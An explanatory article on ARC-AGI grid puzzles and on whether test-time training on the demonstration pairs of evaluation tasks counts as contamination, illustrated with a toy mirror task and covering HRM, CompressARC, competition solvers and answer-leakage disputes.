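# Training on ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles: what counts as contamination in a test of learning

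## What is an ARC puzzle made of, and which part is the answer?

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a collection of grid puzzles that test whether a computer system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the benchmark and runs competitions on it. A solver needs only what researchers call Core Knowledge, which consists of notions that children acquire very early, such as what an object is, how to count a few objects, and what it means for one shape to be inside another. A solver doesn't need language or facts about the world.

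Most ARC puzzles are easy for people but were hard for computers for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, while the winning program in the 2020 competition scored 20%. The winning entry in 2024 scored 53.5%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 competitions to test-time training, in which a model continues to update its weights on the worked examples in the puzzles it has to solve. Critics call this training on the test. Whether they are right depends first on what a puzzle contains and which part is the answer.

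### The parts of a task

ARC's makers call each puzzle a task. A task consists entirely of grids, which are rectangles of cells ranging in size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30. Each cell holds a digit from 0 to 9, which viewing programs display as a colour.

A task opens with demonstration pairs, each consisting of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule makes from it. The median task has three demonstration pairs, and the solver has to find a rule that accounts for all of them. The solver must then apply that rule to a new grid, the test input. Most tasks have one test input. Among the candidate tasks that Chollet and colleagues tried out on human volunteers for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one, 29% had two, and nearly all the rest had three. The answer is the test output, which is the correct output grid for a test input. The solver has to choose the grid's height and width as well as the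 value of every cell.

Tasks come as small text files with two fields, "train" for the demonstration pairs and "test" for the test pairs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* illustrates the format with a miniature task on 2 by 2 grids. The following toy task has the same format, with grids of 3 by 3:

```
{
  "train": [
    {"input":  [[3,0,0], [3,3,0], [0,0,0]],
     "output": [[0,0,3], [0,3,3], [0,0,0]]},

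    {"input":  [[0,5,5], [0,0,5], [5,0,0]],
     "output": [[5,5,0], [5,0,0], [0,0,5]]},

    {"input":  [[1,2,0], [0,0,2], [1,0,0]],
     "output": [[0,2,1], [2,0,0], [0,0,1]]}
  ],
  "test": [
    {"input":  [[4,0,0], [4,6,0], [4,0,6]],
     "output": [[0,0,4], [0,6,4], [6,0,4]]}
  ]
}
```

Each inner bracket is one row of a grid. The rule is "reflect left to right", so each output row is the matching input row reversed. In the test pair, 4 0 0 becomes 0 0 4, 4 6 0 becomes 0 6 4, and 4 0 6 becomes 6 0 4. A solver under evaluation receives everything in this file except the "output" grid under "test".

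The rule is simple, but one example would not have been enough to establish it. From the first pair alone, a solver could just as well conclude that coloured cells slide to the right-hand wall, since 3 0 0 becomes 0 0 3 and 3 3 0 becomes 0 3 3. The second pair rules this out, because the row 0 5 5 is already against the right-hand wall and still becomes 5 5 0. Both pairs also fit a rule in which each block of coloured cells moves to the opposite wall without being reversed. The third pair rules that out, because 1 2 0 becomes 0 2 1 rather than 0 1 2. Solving an ARC task means eliminating possible rules in this way from very little data. The solver's only evidence about the rule is the demonstration pairs and any hints in the test input. Here the test input introduces the colours 4 and 6, which appear in none of the demonstration pairs, but it does not contain the answer.

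### How a solver scores

A solver gets credit only if its output matches the answer exactly. Suppose a solver missed the evidence in the third pair and settled on the rule that blocks cross over without turning. For the test input, it would produce the middle row 0 4 6 instead of 0 6 4. It would get seven of the nine cells right but receive no credit. Some teams track the share of correct cells while developing a solver to see how close its wrong answers are, but that share doesn't count toward the official score.

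A solver, whether a person or a machine, may submit two grids for each test input and gets credit if either is right, a convention known as pass@2. The confused solver above could therefore submit the crossing rule's grid first and the mirror image second. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts, and one outdated line in the instructions of ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the public repository that holds the task files, still has the old number.

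There is also a small inconsistency over tasks with several test inputs. By the repository's definition, a test-taker solves a task only by getting every test input right. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, who ran 189 evaluations on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, describe a scoring rule that gives partial credit:

score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/mᵢ) × Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of tasks, mᵢ is the number of test inputs in task i, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if one of the two grids submitted for test input j of task i is exactly right and 0 otherwise. A solver that gets one of two test inputs right gets half credit for the task under this formula and none under the all-or-nothing definition. The 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 have 172 test inputs in total, so the choice of rule can shift a score somewhat. Neither rule gives credit for the demonstration pairs, since the solver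 already has their outputs.

### Two meanings of "train"

The terms used in ARC-AGI's files cause a lot of confusion. ARC-AGI has a training set and several evaluation sets, which are separate collections of whole tasks. Developers can build and train their systems on the training set, while the evaluation sets test systems on tasks they have not seen before. But every task in every collection has a "train" field and a "test" field, so an evaluation task has "train" pairs, and a training task has a "test" pair with its answer.

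The sentence "they trained on the evaluation set" can mean two very different things. The model may have learned only from the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, which any solver has to look at, or it may have learned from the complete files, including the answers. A reader who doesn't know the file format will probably assume that the model saw the answers. It is clearer to use "training set" only for the collection of tasks and "demonstration pairs" for the examples inside a task.

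Crossing the two kinds of task with the three parts of a task gives six cells:

| Part of the task | Task in the training set | Task in an evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pairs (the "train" field) | Open to any kind of training | The solver always receives them; training on them is the disputed practice |
| Test inputs | Open to any kind of training | The solver always receives them; some solvers train on these too |
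| Test outputs | Open to any kind of training | **ANSWER LEAKAGE if they reach the model or its developer before scoring** |

Answers can leak through a developer even if the model is never given the correct grid. If a developer looks up the toy task's test output, sees a mirror image and therefore adds a mirroring routine to the program, the program now contains information from the answer.

The top right-hand cell, which covers the demonstration pairs of an evaluation task, is the awkward one. These pairs are labelled data, since each input comes with its correct output, and they belong to the "evaluation set". In most of machine learning, a model must not train on labelled data from the evaluation set. In ARC, though, the benchmark provides these pairs for the solver to study, and the solver's score depends on a different grid.

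### The sets and who can see them

ARC has three kinds of evaluation set, which differ in who has access to the tasks. The public set is open to everyone. The semi-private set is not available for download, but the foundation uses it to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces, so the providers' servers receive the tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* says the foundation added this set in mid-2024 to test closed-source models. The private set has had no such exposure, and the foundation uses it for the final ranking in its competitions.

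| Set | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 1,000 |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 |

One official document, Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, differs from the table. It lists only 400 public training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, "imported from ARC-AGI-1". The dataset guide, the task repository and ARC Prize's benchmark page, *ARC-AGI-2*, all list 1,000. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, an outside description, gives a total of 1,360 tasks, which also implies 1,000 for training. According to the repository, the training set combines tasks from ARC-AGI-1 with new ones. The figure of 400 most likely covers only part of the older material, and 1,000 is the number to use.

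ARC-AGI-2 keeps the task format of ARC-AGI-1 but makes the rules harder, often by combining several in one task. It also makes public and hidden scores easier to compare. In ARC-AGI-1, nobody had matched the evaluation sets for difficulty, and the public tasks turned out to be generally easier than the private ones, so a solver could score lower on the private set for that reason alone. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested candidate tasks on about 400 members of the public, then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three evaluation sets. If a solver does much better on the public set than on a hidden one, unequal difficulty for people is therefore not a good explanation.

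Anyone can download the answers to the public evaluation tasks, which are in the same files as the questions, as in the toy task. A developer who wants an honest score has to remove the answers or make sure that the training code never reads them. Outsiders can inspect that code if it is open, but they still rely on the developer's word that the model did not see the test outputs. The organisers keep the answers to the private set secret. A competition entry runs on a fixed machine without internet access, receives the demonstration pairs and test inputs, and returns its predicted output grids.

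ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the static puzzles with interactive, turn-based environments. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by acting how the environment works and what counts as winning. There are 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private environments. They have no demonstration pairs, so the dispute over training on those pairs concerns the two older versions.

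### A test of learning

ARC can be understood as a test of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In an ordinary machine-learning problem, a model learns one thing, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs. The developer trains it on most of a set of thousands of labelled photographs and keeps the rest back to check whether it can handle new ones. In meta-learning, the unit is a whole learning problem. Each ARC task is one such problem, with its own few labelled examples (the demonstration pairs) and its own held-back case (the test pair). The score is an average over many tasks and is meant to show how well a system learns something new, whereas an ordinary test score shows how well it has learned one particular thing.

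For the test to work, the answer to one task must not reveal the answer to another. The ARC-AGI-2 team compared candidate tasks side by side and treated two as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. Knowing that the toy task is about mirror images does not help with a task about counting shapes. More general ideas and skills can carry over, such as symmetry, looking for objects, and finding a rule that fits three examples. A system may properly learn these from the training set, and the evaluation set then tests it on rules it has not seen.

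A meta-learning test has two boundaries where an ordinary test has one. The first separates the training tasks from the evaluation tasks, and the second separates the demonstration pairs within each task from the test output. A solver that trains on the demonstration pairs of evaluation tasks crosses the first boundary but not the second. People who think of contamination in terms of whole datasets consider this a violation, while those who think of each task as a lesson followed by a question consider it a legitimate use of the lesson.

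The format determines what information a solver receives but leaves largely open how the solver should learn from it. A person studies the demonstration pairs. A language model can read them in its prompt without changing its weights. A solver that uses test-time training updates its weights on them, and some solvers do this for all the evaluation tasks together, so the demonstration pairs of one task can influence the answer to another.

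*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, examines one solver of this kind. It concludes that training on the demonstration pairs of evaluation tasks involves no data leakage, because the model never sees the test pairs during training. That answers the charge that the solver had the answers, but it does not fully address a concern that a Hacker News commenter raised with evilmathkid, the developer of another such solver. The commenter was less concerned about cheating than about the benchmark's purpose, because a model trained on benchmark material may become good at that benchmark and at nothing else.

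Both points concern the same case, which is narrower than "training on the test" suggests. A solver has updated its weights on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, and perhaps on their test inputs, but neither the solver nor its developer has had access to the test outputs. Does its score on those tasks still show how well it learns new ones, or has the training contaminated the result?

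## How can a model train on an evaluation puzzle without seeing the answer?

A model can train on an evaluation task without seeing its answer because each demonstration pair includes both an input and its output. A solver can set one pair aside, predict its output from the others and adjust the model's weights according to the error before it attempts the test input. Some solvers train on one task at a time, others pool every task in the evaluation set, and some also train on the test inputs.

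### Five levels of access

Suppose an evaluation set has n tasks, and task i has a set of demonstration pairs, Dᵢ, a test input, tᵢ, and an answer, aᵢ, which the solver never receives. Let θ be the model's weights before it trains on any evaluation task, and let Train(θ; …) be the weights after training from θ on the material listed after the semicolon.

| Level | What the solver does | Weights it uses on task i |
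|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the demonstration pairs as context, with weights fixed | θ |
| 2 | Trains on the demonstration pairs of task i alone | Train(θ; Dᵢ) |
| 3 | Trains on the demonstration pairs and test input of task i alone | Train(θ; Dᵢ, tᵢ) |
| 4 | Trains on the demonstration pairs of all evaluation tasks | Train(θ; D₁, …, Dₙ) |
| 5 | Trains on the demonstration pairs and test inputs of all evaluation tasks | Train(θ; D₁, …, Dₙ, t₁, …, tₙ) |
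| Beyond 5 | Trains on test outputs | Train(θ; …, aᵢ), which is **ANSWER LEAKAGE** |

At every level, the solver must read the test input to produce its answer. The levels differ only in which data changes its weights.

A solver at level 1 can still make heavy use of the demonstration outputs. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write thousands of candidate Python programs for each task and kept those that turned every demonstration input into its correct output. This search uses labelled data from an evaluation task, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and critics of test-time training do not usually object to it. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the demonstration pairs still gave a wrong answer on the test input.

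At Level 3, a model can train on the test input without its output by learning to predict the input grid itself, cell by cell, as a language model learns to predict the next word. On the mirror-image toy task, a solver that did this would adjust its weights to the test input's new colours, 4 and 6, before trying to answer.

At levels 4 and 5, a solver uses one set of weights for the whole evaluation set. The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde (evilmathkid), describes one such solver, a small transformer trained from scratch at test time on the training and evaluation tasks together, with the test outputs hidden. Two small recursive models, HRM and TRM, are also trained jointly on the tasks.

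The most important boundary for contamination is between levels 3 and 4. At levels 1, 2 and 3, the answer to task i depends only on θ, Dᵢ and tᵢ. Per-task training changes how the solver processes the demonstration pairs, but it adds no information that a solver with fixed weights lacks. If the organisers deleted every other task from the evaluation set, the answer to task i would stay the same, apart from chance variation. Under joint training it could change, because the answer also depends on the other tasks' demonstration pairs and, at level 5, on their test inputs. None of the five levels uses aᵢ in any training on the evaluation set, but θ could already encode the answers from earlier training.

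The literature has no settled name for these distinctions, and a reader can't tell from the word "transductive" alone what a solver trained on. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) uses "transductive" for solvers that learn all the test tasks together and "inductive" for a solver that trains on each one separately. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes its own per-task training as a form of transductive learning. Li and colleagues use "transduction" to mean predicting the output grid directly instead of writing a program for it, whether or not the weights change.

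### Test-time training on the toy task

Akyürek and colleagues designed their procedure, which works at level 2, for language models that receive grids as text. The previous section's toy task, whose rule is "reflect left to right", illustrates the procedure with a simpler set of augmentations than theirs.

The solver begins by turning the three demonstration pairs into three mock tests. It holds out each pair in turn and keeps the other two as demonstrations:

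```
study pairs 1 and 2  ->  predict the output of pair 3
study pairs 1 and 3  ->  predict the output of pair 2
study pairs 2 and 3  ->  predict the output of pair 1
```

The right answer to each mock test comes from a demonstration pair, so the solver already has it. The first mock test, which uses pair 3 as the test, is especially useful because only that pair rules out the mistaken rule in which blocks of colour cross over without being reversed. A model that applies this rule will get pair 3 wrong, and training then adjusts its weights to make that mistake less likely.

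Three examples are too few to train on, so the solver makes more by augmentation. It can swap the order of the two remaining demonstrations. It can turn all the grids of a mock test by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with or without a mirror flip, which gives eight orientations. It can also recolour them, for instance by changing every 3 to a 7. With the original colours and four recolourings, the count for the toy task is

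3 mock tests × 2 orders × 8 orientations × 5 colourings = 240 training examples.

Akyürek and colleagues capped the number of training examples at 250 per task. They also created variations by shifting the grids a few cells, doubling their size, or attaching a mirrored copy to one side.

Augmentation preserves the relation between input and output, but it can change the rule that describes it. Here is the first demonstration pair before and after a clockwise turn of 90 degrees:

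```
            original      turned 90 degrees

input        3 0 0             0 3 3
             3 3 0             0 3 0
             0 0 0             0 0 0

output       0 0 3             0 0 0
             0 3 3             0 3 0
             0 0 0             0 3 3
```

The original pair shows a left-right reflection, which reverses each row. Turning the pair makes this an up-down reflection, which swaps the top and bottom rows and keeps the order within each row. In general, if f is the task's rule and r is the rotation, the turned task follows the rule r(f(r⁻¹(x))), which turns the grid back, applies the original rule, and turns the result again.

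Of the 240 examples, 120 therefore involve left-right reflection and 120 up-down reflection. To do well, the model has to use the two demonstrations to tell which reflection applies, rather than learn to reverse every row. The real test requires the same skill.

This works only if the model sees other demonstrations as context for the pair it trains on. Without them, the toy task would give it contradictory examples, because a single input grid doesn't show whether it has been rotated. Solvers that train on single pairs need another way to tell the versions apart. Some attach a learned vector, called a task embedding, to each task or to each augmented version of it.

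The solver then updates the weights. For each mock test, the model receives two demonstration pairs and the held-out input, and training adjusts it to give the held-out output a higher probability. In symbols, training reduces

loss = − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | Cⱼ, xⱼ; θᵢ)

where j runs over the 240 examples, xⱼ and yⱼ are the held-out input and output, Cⱼ is the pair of demonstrations shown with them, and θᵢ is the set of weights for this task. The loss falls as the model becomes more confident of the correct grids. Akyürek and colleagues also added a term for the outputs of the demonstrations themselves, from the second one onward, which helped slightly.

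The solver keeps the model's main weights unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. It goes through the examples twice in batches of two, so 240 examples would mean 240 updates. Each task gets a new adapter, so nothing learned on one task carries over to the next.

The solver now uses the real test input for the first time. It can present the test in all eight orientations, each with two orders of the demonstrations, and collect 16 predictions. Rotated by 90 degrees, the test input has the rows 4 4 4, 0 6 0 and 6 0 0. If the model has learned the rule from the rotated demonstrations, it swaps the top and bottom rows and produces 6 0 0, 0 6 0 and 4 4 4. The solver then undoes the rotation, which gives 0 0 4, 0 6 4 and 6 0 4, the correct answer to the original task.

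The solver turns all 16 predictions back to the original orientation and compares them. Suppose nine agree on the correct grid, four match the grid that the mistaken crossing rule produces, and three contain other errors. The solver submits the two most common grids and gets credit under pass@2. Voting helps because a language model receives a rotated grid as a different string of text, so its mistakes tend to vary between versions, while correct predictions agree. Akyürek and colleagues voted in two rounds, first within each transformation and then across them, and found that this worked better than a single vote over all the predictions.

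The toy task's answer appears in none of the 240 training examples and plays no part in the vote.

### Four solvers and what they trained on

The procedure made a large difference to weak models. Akyürek and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion parameters on 80 tasks from the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, and the procedure raised the number it solved from 5 to 29. Their paper prints these figures as percentages, but they are consistent with the losses it reports for each ablation only if they are counts of tasks. Without the augmentations the model solved 16 fewer tasks, and with training on single pairs it solved 11 fewer. The researchers had tuned the learning rate and other settings on the same 80 tasks, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

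Test-time training raised the score of the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model on all 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. A stronger model trained by Li and colleagues reached 53.0% with the same method. Adding Li and colleagues' program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%, though one table in the paper and the organisers' leaderboard both give 62.8% for this ensemble. These results date from 2024 and no longer reflect what AI can do, but the method remains a clear example of how a solver can train on evaluation tasks without their answers.

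The program-writing model expresses a rule in code and tests it against the demonstration pairs, while the other model predicts the grid directly. Li and colleagues found that the two solved largely different tasks. Their ensemble tried the programs first and used direct prediction only when no program fitted the demonstration pairs. They trained both models beforehand on up to 400,000 synthetic puzzles, which a language model had produced by varying and recombining 160 handwritten programs for tasks in the training set.

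Li and colleagues used test-time training only for the model that predicts grids directly, and they trained it on all the tasks together (level 4). They reportedly made about 12,000 mock problems from the demonstration pairs of the evaluation set. This raised the model's score on the public evaluation tasks from 29.125% to 39.25%. Choosing answers that stayed likely across augmented versions of a task raised it to 43%, and the full ensemble reached 56.75%. Akyürek and colleagues trained the same underlying model on one task at a time and scored 53.0%, but they also changed the augmentations and the voting, so the gap between 39.25% and 53.0% does not isolate the effect of per-task training.

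Both systems had learned from a great many ARC-like puzzles before they attempted an evaluation task. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has no pretraining and uses no data except the puzzle it is solving. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues describe it as a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights, trains on a single puzzle and produces a single answer. Each puzzle gets a new network. Even so, CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

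CompressARC relies on the minimum description length principle, according to which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of it. In the toy task, the known grids have 63 cells: 27 in the demonstration inputs, 27 in the demonstration outputs and 9 in the test input. Instead of listing all 63, one can list the 36 cells of the four inputs and add the instruction "reflect left to right", which generates the other 27. This description is shorter, and the same instruction generates the missing test output. CompressARC searches for a short description by gradient descent, using a loss that penalises both a complicated network and errors in reproducing the known grids. Since the test input is among the grids to describe, the method belongs at level 3.

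CompressARC is the hardest case for the view that all training on evaluation tasks is cheating. The network learns only from the puzzle it is solving, although its designers built some useful assumptions into its structure, such as the equivalence of rotated grids. Without training on that puzzle, its weights would be random. A ban on such training would therefore leave CompressARC unable to attempt the test, while a large language model trained on thousands of similar puzzles could still take it.

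VARC, a vision model, is another example of level 2, with images in place of text. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu et al., 2025) treats a puzzle as an image to transform into another image, and reports a score of 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. According to *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, VARC first trains on the tasks in the training set and on hundreds of thousands of extra examples from RE-ARC, a program that generates new grids for those tasks. At test time, separately for each evaluation task, it makes augmented versions of the task, adjusts both its general weights and a set of task-specific parameters on the demonstration pairs, and combines its predictions by voting.

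### Training on hidden tasks in competition

All these scores come from public tasks, so readers have to trust that the developers kept the published answers out of training. ARC Prize's competitions remove most of the need for that trust, because entries run offline on hidden tasks. An entry that trains on those tasks does so during the scored run, without the answers.

The leading entries of 2024 trained on evaluation puzzles without seeing the answers. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) traces test-time training on ARC to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman in 2023. In the 2024 contest, each entry had 12 hours on a single graphics processor to solve 100 private tasks, or about seven minutes per task. The winning team, the ARChitects, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on augmented demonstration pairs and preferred answers that stayed stable when the grids were rotated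 or recoloured. They scored 53.5%.

Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. It pretrained its model on the public evaluation set and synthetic puzzles, then fine-tuned the model on each private task during the run. The pretraining would have invalidated a score on the public evaluation set, but it did not reveal the answers to the private tasks.

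The 2025 contest used the harder tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and the top three entries again used test-time training. The winning team, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' 2024 solution and added a lot of synthetic data. NVIDIA, which employs team members Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, says their model has 4 billion parameters. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private tasks, and ARC Prize put the cost at $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new kind of language model that repeatedly refined its own answer. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, combining test-time training with votes over augmented versions of each task.

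The organisers gave first prize two years running to teams whose models trained on the evaluation tasks, and they described the method openly in their own reports, so they plainly did not regard it as cheating. The competition format also allows a model to train on many tasks jointly. Nguyen and Trinh explain that a single 12-hour run on ARC-AGI-2 covers all 240 hidden tasks, semi-private and private together, so a program could pool the demonstration pairs from all of them.

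It is less clear how the 2026 winners worked. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the target in the results the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Neither article explains whether Chen's system updated its weights on the private tasks.

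At least one strong entry appears not to have used such training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which ranks entries on the semi-private tasks. Several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. One version used weights that Frieder had improved by reinforcement learning, but the program loaded them at the start of the run. This suggests that the system belongs at level 1 and used the demonstration pairs to check programs, as Li and colleagues did.

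High scores on ARC-AGI-2 therefore no longer seem to require test-time training, although the 2026 winners may still have used it. ARC Prize requires prizewinners to publish their code, so anyone can check what Chen's program did with the hidden puzzles during its 12 hours.

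## Why were two small recursive models accused of training on the test?

The dispute over training on evaluation tasks reached a wide audience in June 2025, when Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters, trained from random weights on about 1,000 examples. Two far larger models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, had scored 34.5% and 21.2%. Discussions of the paper on X drew more than 4 million views by ARC Prize's count, and some readers soon suspected that HRM had been trained on the test.

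HRM is a recursive model, meaning it applies the same small network repeatedly to its own internal state. A fast module and a slow module take turns updating that state, and an outer loop repeats the process up to 16 times so the model can revise its draft of the output grid. Wang and colleagues based this design on the different speeds at which parts of the brain work. The suspicion came from the training data and from what the model receives when it has to answer, and had little to do with the loops.

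### What HRM trained on

HRM's training data for ARC-AGI-1 came from 960 tasks:

- the 400 tasks in the training set
- 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a separate collection of similar puzzles
- the 400 tasks in the public evaluation set, which Wang and colleagues also used to score the model

HRM trained on the demonstration pairs from the evaluation tasks, but not their test pairs. It used both the demonstration pairs and the test pairs, with answers, from the training set, as any developer may.

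The figure of 1,000 examples is roughly the number of tasks. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), Neri, Gaeta and colleagues ran the official code and counted 3,988 input-output pairs before augmentation. The code then makes up to 1,000 extra versions of each task by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. After it drops duplicates, 3,633,426 training sequences remain.

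This gap caused some of the early scepticism. In hansmayer's Hacker News thread *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a commenter called lumost doubted that anyone could train a model of this size from scratch on 1,000 data points, and suspected overfitting. Another, smokel, read the code and pointed out the thousandfold augmentation. A third replied that the model learns little from the extra versions except the puzzles' symmetries. That is fair, because a rotated puzzle contains no new evidence about its rule. The 1,000 figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how much independent material HRM had, but a poor measure of how much training it did.

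### A learned vector in place of the demonstrations

A language model that attempts an ARC task has the demonstration pairs in its prompt. When HRM answers, it receives only the test input and a task embedding, which is a vector of 512 learned numbers. HRM's code splits each task into separate input-output pairs and labels each pair with an identifier for the task and the augmentation applied to it. This identifier selects the embedding from a large table.

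The toy task from the first section, whose rule is "reflect left to right", would give HRM training examples like these, with a slash between the rows of a grid:

```
identifier              input                    output

toy task, original      3 0 0 / 3 3 0 / 0 0 0    0 0 3 / 0 3 3 / 0 0 0
toy task, original      0 5 5 / 0 0 5 / 5 0 0    5 5 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 5
toy task, original      1 2 0 / 0 0 2 / 1 0 0    0 2 1 / 2 0 0 / 0 0 1
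toy task, turned 90°    0 3 3 / 0 3 0 / 0 0 0    0 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 3 3
```

and later this question:

```
toy task, original      4 0 0 / 4 6 0 / 4 0 6    ?
```

Nothing in the question's grid shows that the rule is a reflection. The model can apply this rule only because training has shaped the vector for "toy task, original" to make the network reverse each row. The rotated version needs its own vector because its rule is to swap the top and bottom rows.

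In symbols, let w be the weights of the shared network f, and let eᵢₐ be the embedding for task i under augmentation a. Training reduces

loss = Σᵢ Σₐ Σⱼ ℓ( f(a(xᵢⱼ), eᵢₐ; w), a(yᵢⱼ) )

where xᵢⱼ and yᵢⱼ are the input and output of pair j in task i, and ℓ measures the error in the predicted grid. For a test input tᵢ, the model computes f(a(tᵢ), eᵢₐ; w) for each augmentation, turns each prediction back to the original orientation and colours, and submits the two most common grids. The demonstration pairs do not appear in that expression. They influence the answer only through the values that training has given to eᵢₐ and w. Every evaluation task helps to shape w, so this is joint training, which the previous section called level 4.

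HRM cannot attempt a task it has not trained on, because a new task has no identifier and no row in the table. An untrained row would give the network no information about the task. To test HRM on 100 semi-private tasks, ARC Prize had to train it on their demonstration pairs during the scored run, which took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50. HRM needs this test-time training to answer at all, whereas most test-time training is an optional step that improves a model already able to answer.

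Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving the model the demonstration pairs as context. They said this worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but embeddings did much better on ARC's own small dataset. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

The table of embeddings is far larger than the network. Neri and colleagues count 27,276,290 parameters in HRM's network and 448,720,384 in its table. At 512 numbers per row, the table has

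448,720,384 ÷ 512 = 876,407 rows,

or about 913 for each of the 960 tasks. The advertised figure of 27 million covers only the network, and the table is about 16 times as large. If the rows are spread evenly over the tasks, the 400 evaluation tasks account for about 187 million of these numbers, nearly seven times the size of the network.

It would be misleading, though, to call HRM a model with 476 million parameters without adding that each prediction uses only the network and a single row of the table. In *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?*, Jim, Kolawole and colleagues (2026) worked on a later model of the same kind with a smaller table, which still took up 99.4 MB against 26.7 MB for the network. They kept the table in slower storage and loaded only the 2 KB row for the current puzzle, with no loss of accuracy. The table holds the model's information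 about each task, much as a prompt does for a language model, and prompts aren't counted as parameters. But the table is the product of long training on the demonstration pairs, while a prompt contains the pairs as the benchmark supplies them.

### The accusation

The charge that HRM had seen the answers came largely from one sentence, in which Wang and colleagues originally wrote that they started with "all input-output example pairs in the training and the evaluation sets". Anyone who took "evaluation set" in its usual machine-learning sense would conclude that the model had trained on the test outputs. They also wrote that at test time the model solved 1,000 augmented variants of each test input. To some readers, this sounded as if the supposedly new test consisted of altered copies of puzzles whose answers the model already had.

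Other readers replied that "example pairs" meant only the demonstration pairs. Wang and colleagues later reworded the passage to specify "all demonstration pairs along with test inputs from the evaluation set" and added that they compared the model's outputs with withheld test labels.

The new wording could mean that HRM also trained on the test inputs. Neri and colleagues describe those inputs as reserved for evaluation. The inputs also have no obvious use in training, because HRM learns by comparing its prediction with a correct output grid, and a test input comes without one.

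A milder complaint still applied after the correction. A forum commenter who had read the paper and much of the code worked out that HRM must have trained on the evaluation tasks, since it had no other way to learn their embeddings. The commenter did not consider this foul play but found the result less impressive for two reasons. First, HRM was fine-tuning on each task's examples, whereas a few-shot learner would read them as context. Second, it had trained on the harder evaluation tasks as well as the easier training set, so its score did not show that it could generalize from easy puzzles to hard ones. The commenter added that CompressARC, the network that trains on a single puzzle, had already reached 20%.

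Both reasons describe HRM accurately. They matter most for the comparison that made the paper famous. Wang and colleagues compared language models' scores from the official leaderboard with the score of a model that had trained at length on the evaluation tasks. They also described ARC-AGI-1 as hard for existing methods mainly because it requires generalising to "entirely new tasks". When HRM produced its answers, the test grids were new to it but the tasks were not.

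### No leakage, but memorised solutions

ARC Prize (2025) published its own examination of HRM on 15 August. It roughly reproduced the public score and found no data leakage. HRM's 32% score on the semi-private tasks supports this finding, since their answers were not available online.

But in the same post, ARC Prize wrote that most of HRM's performance comes from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". Kellogg (2025) summed up the post's findings the same day in *HRM confirmed by ARC-AGI team, but also dismissed as non-generalizable*, writing that the model "mostly just memorized answers". If that were literally true, the finding of no leakage would be false.

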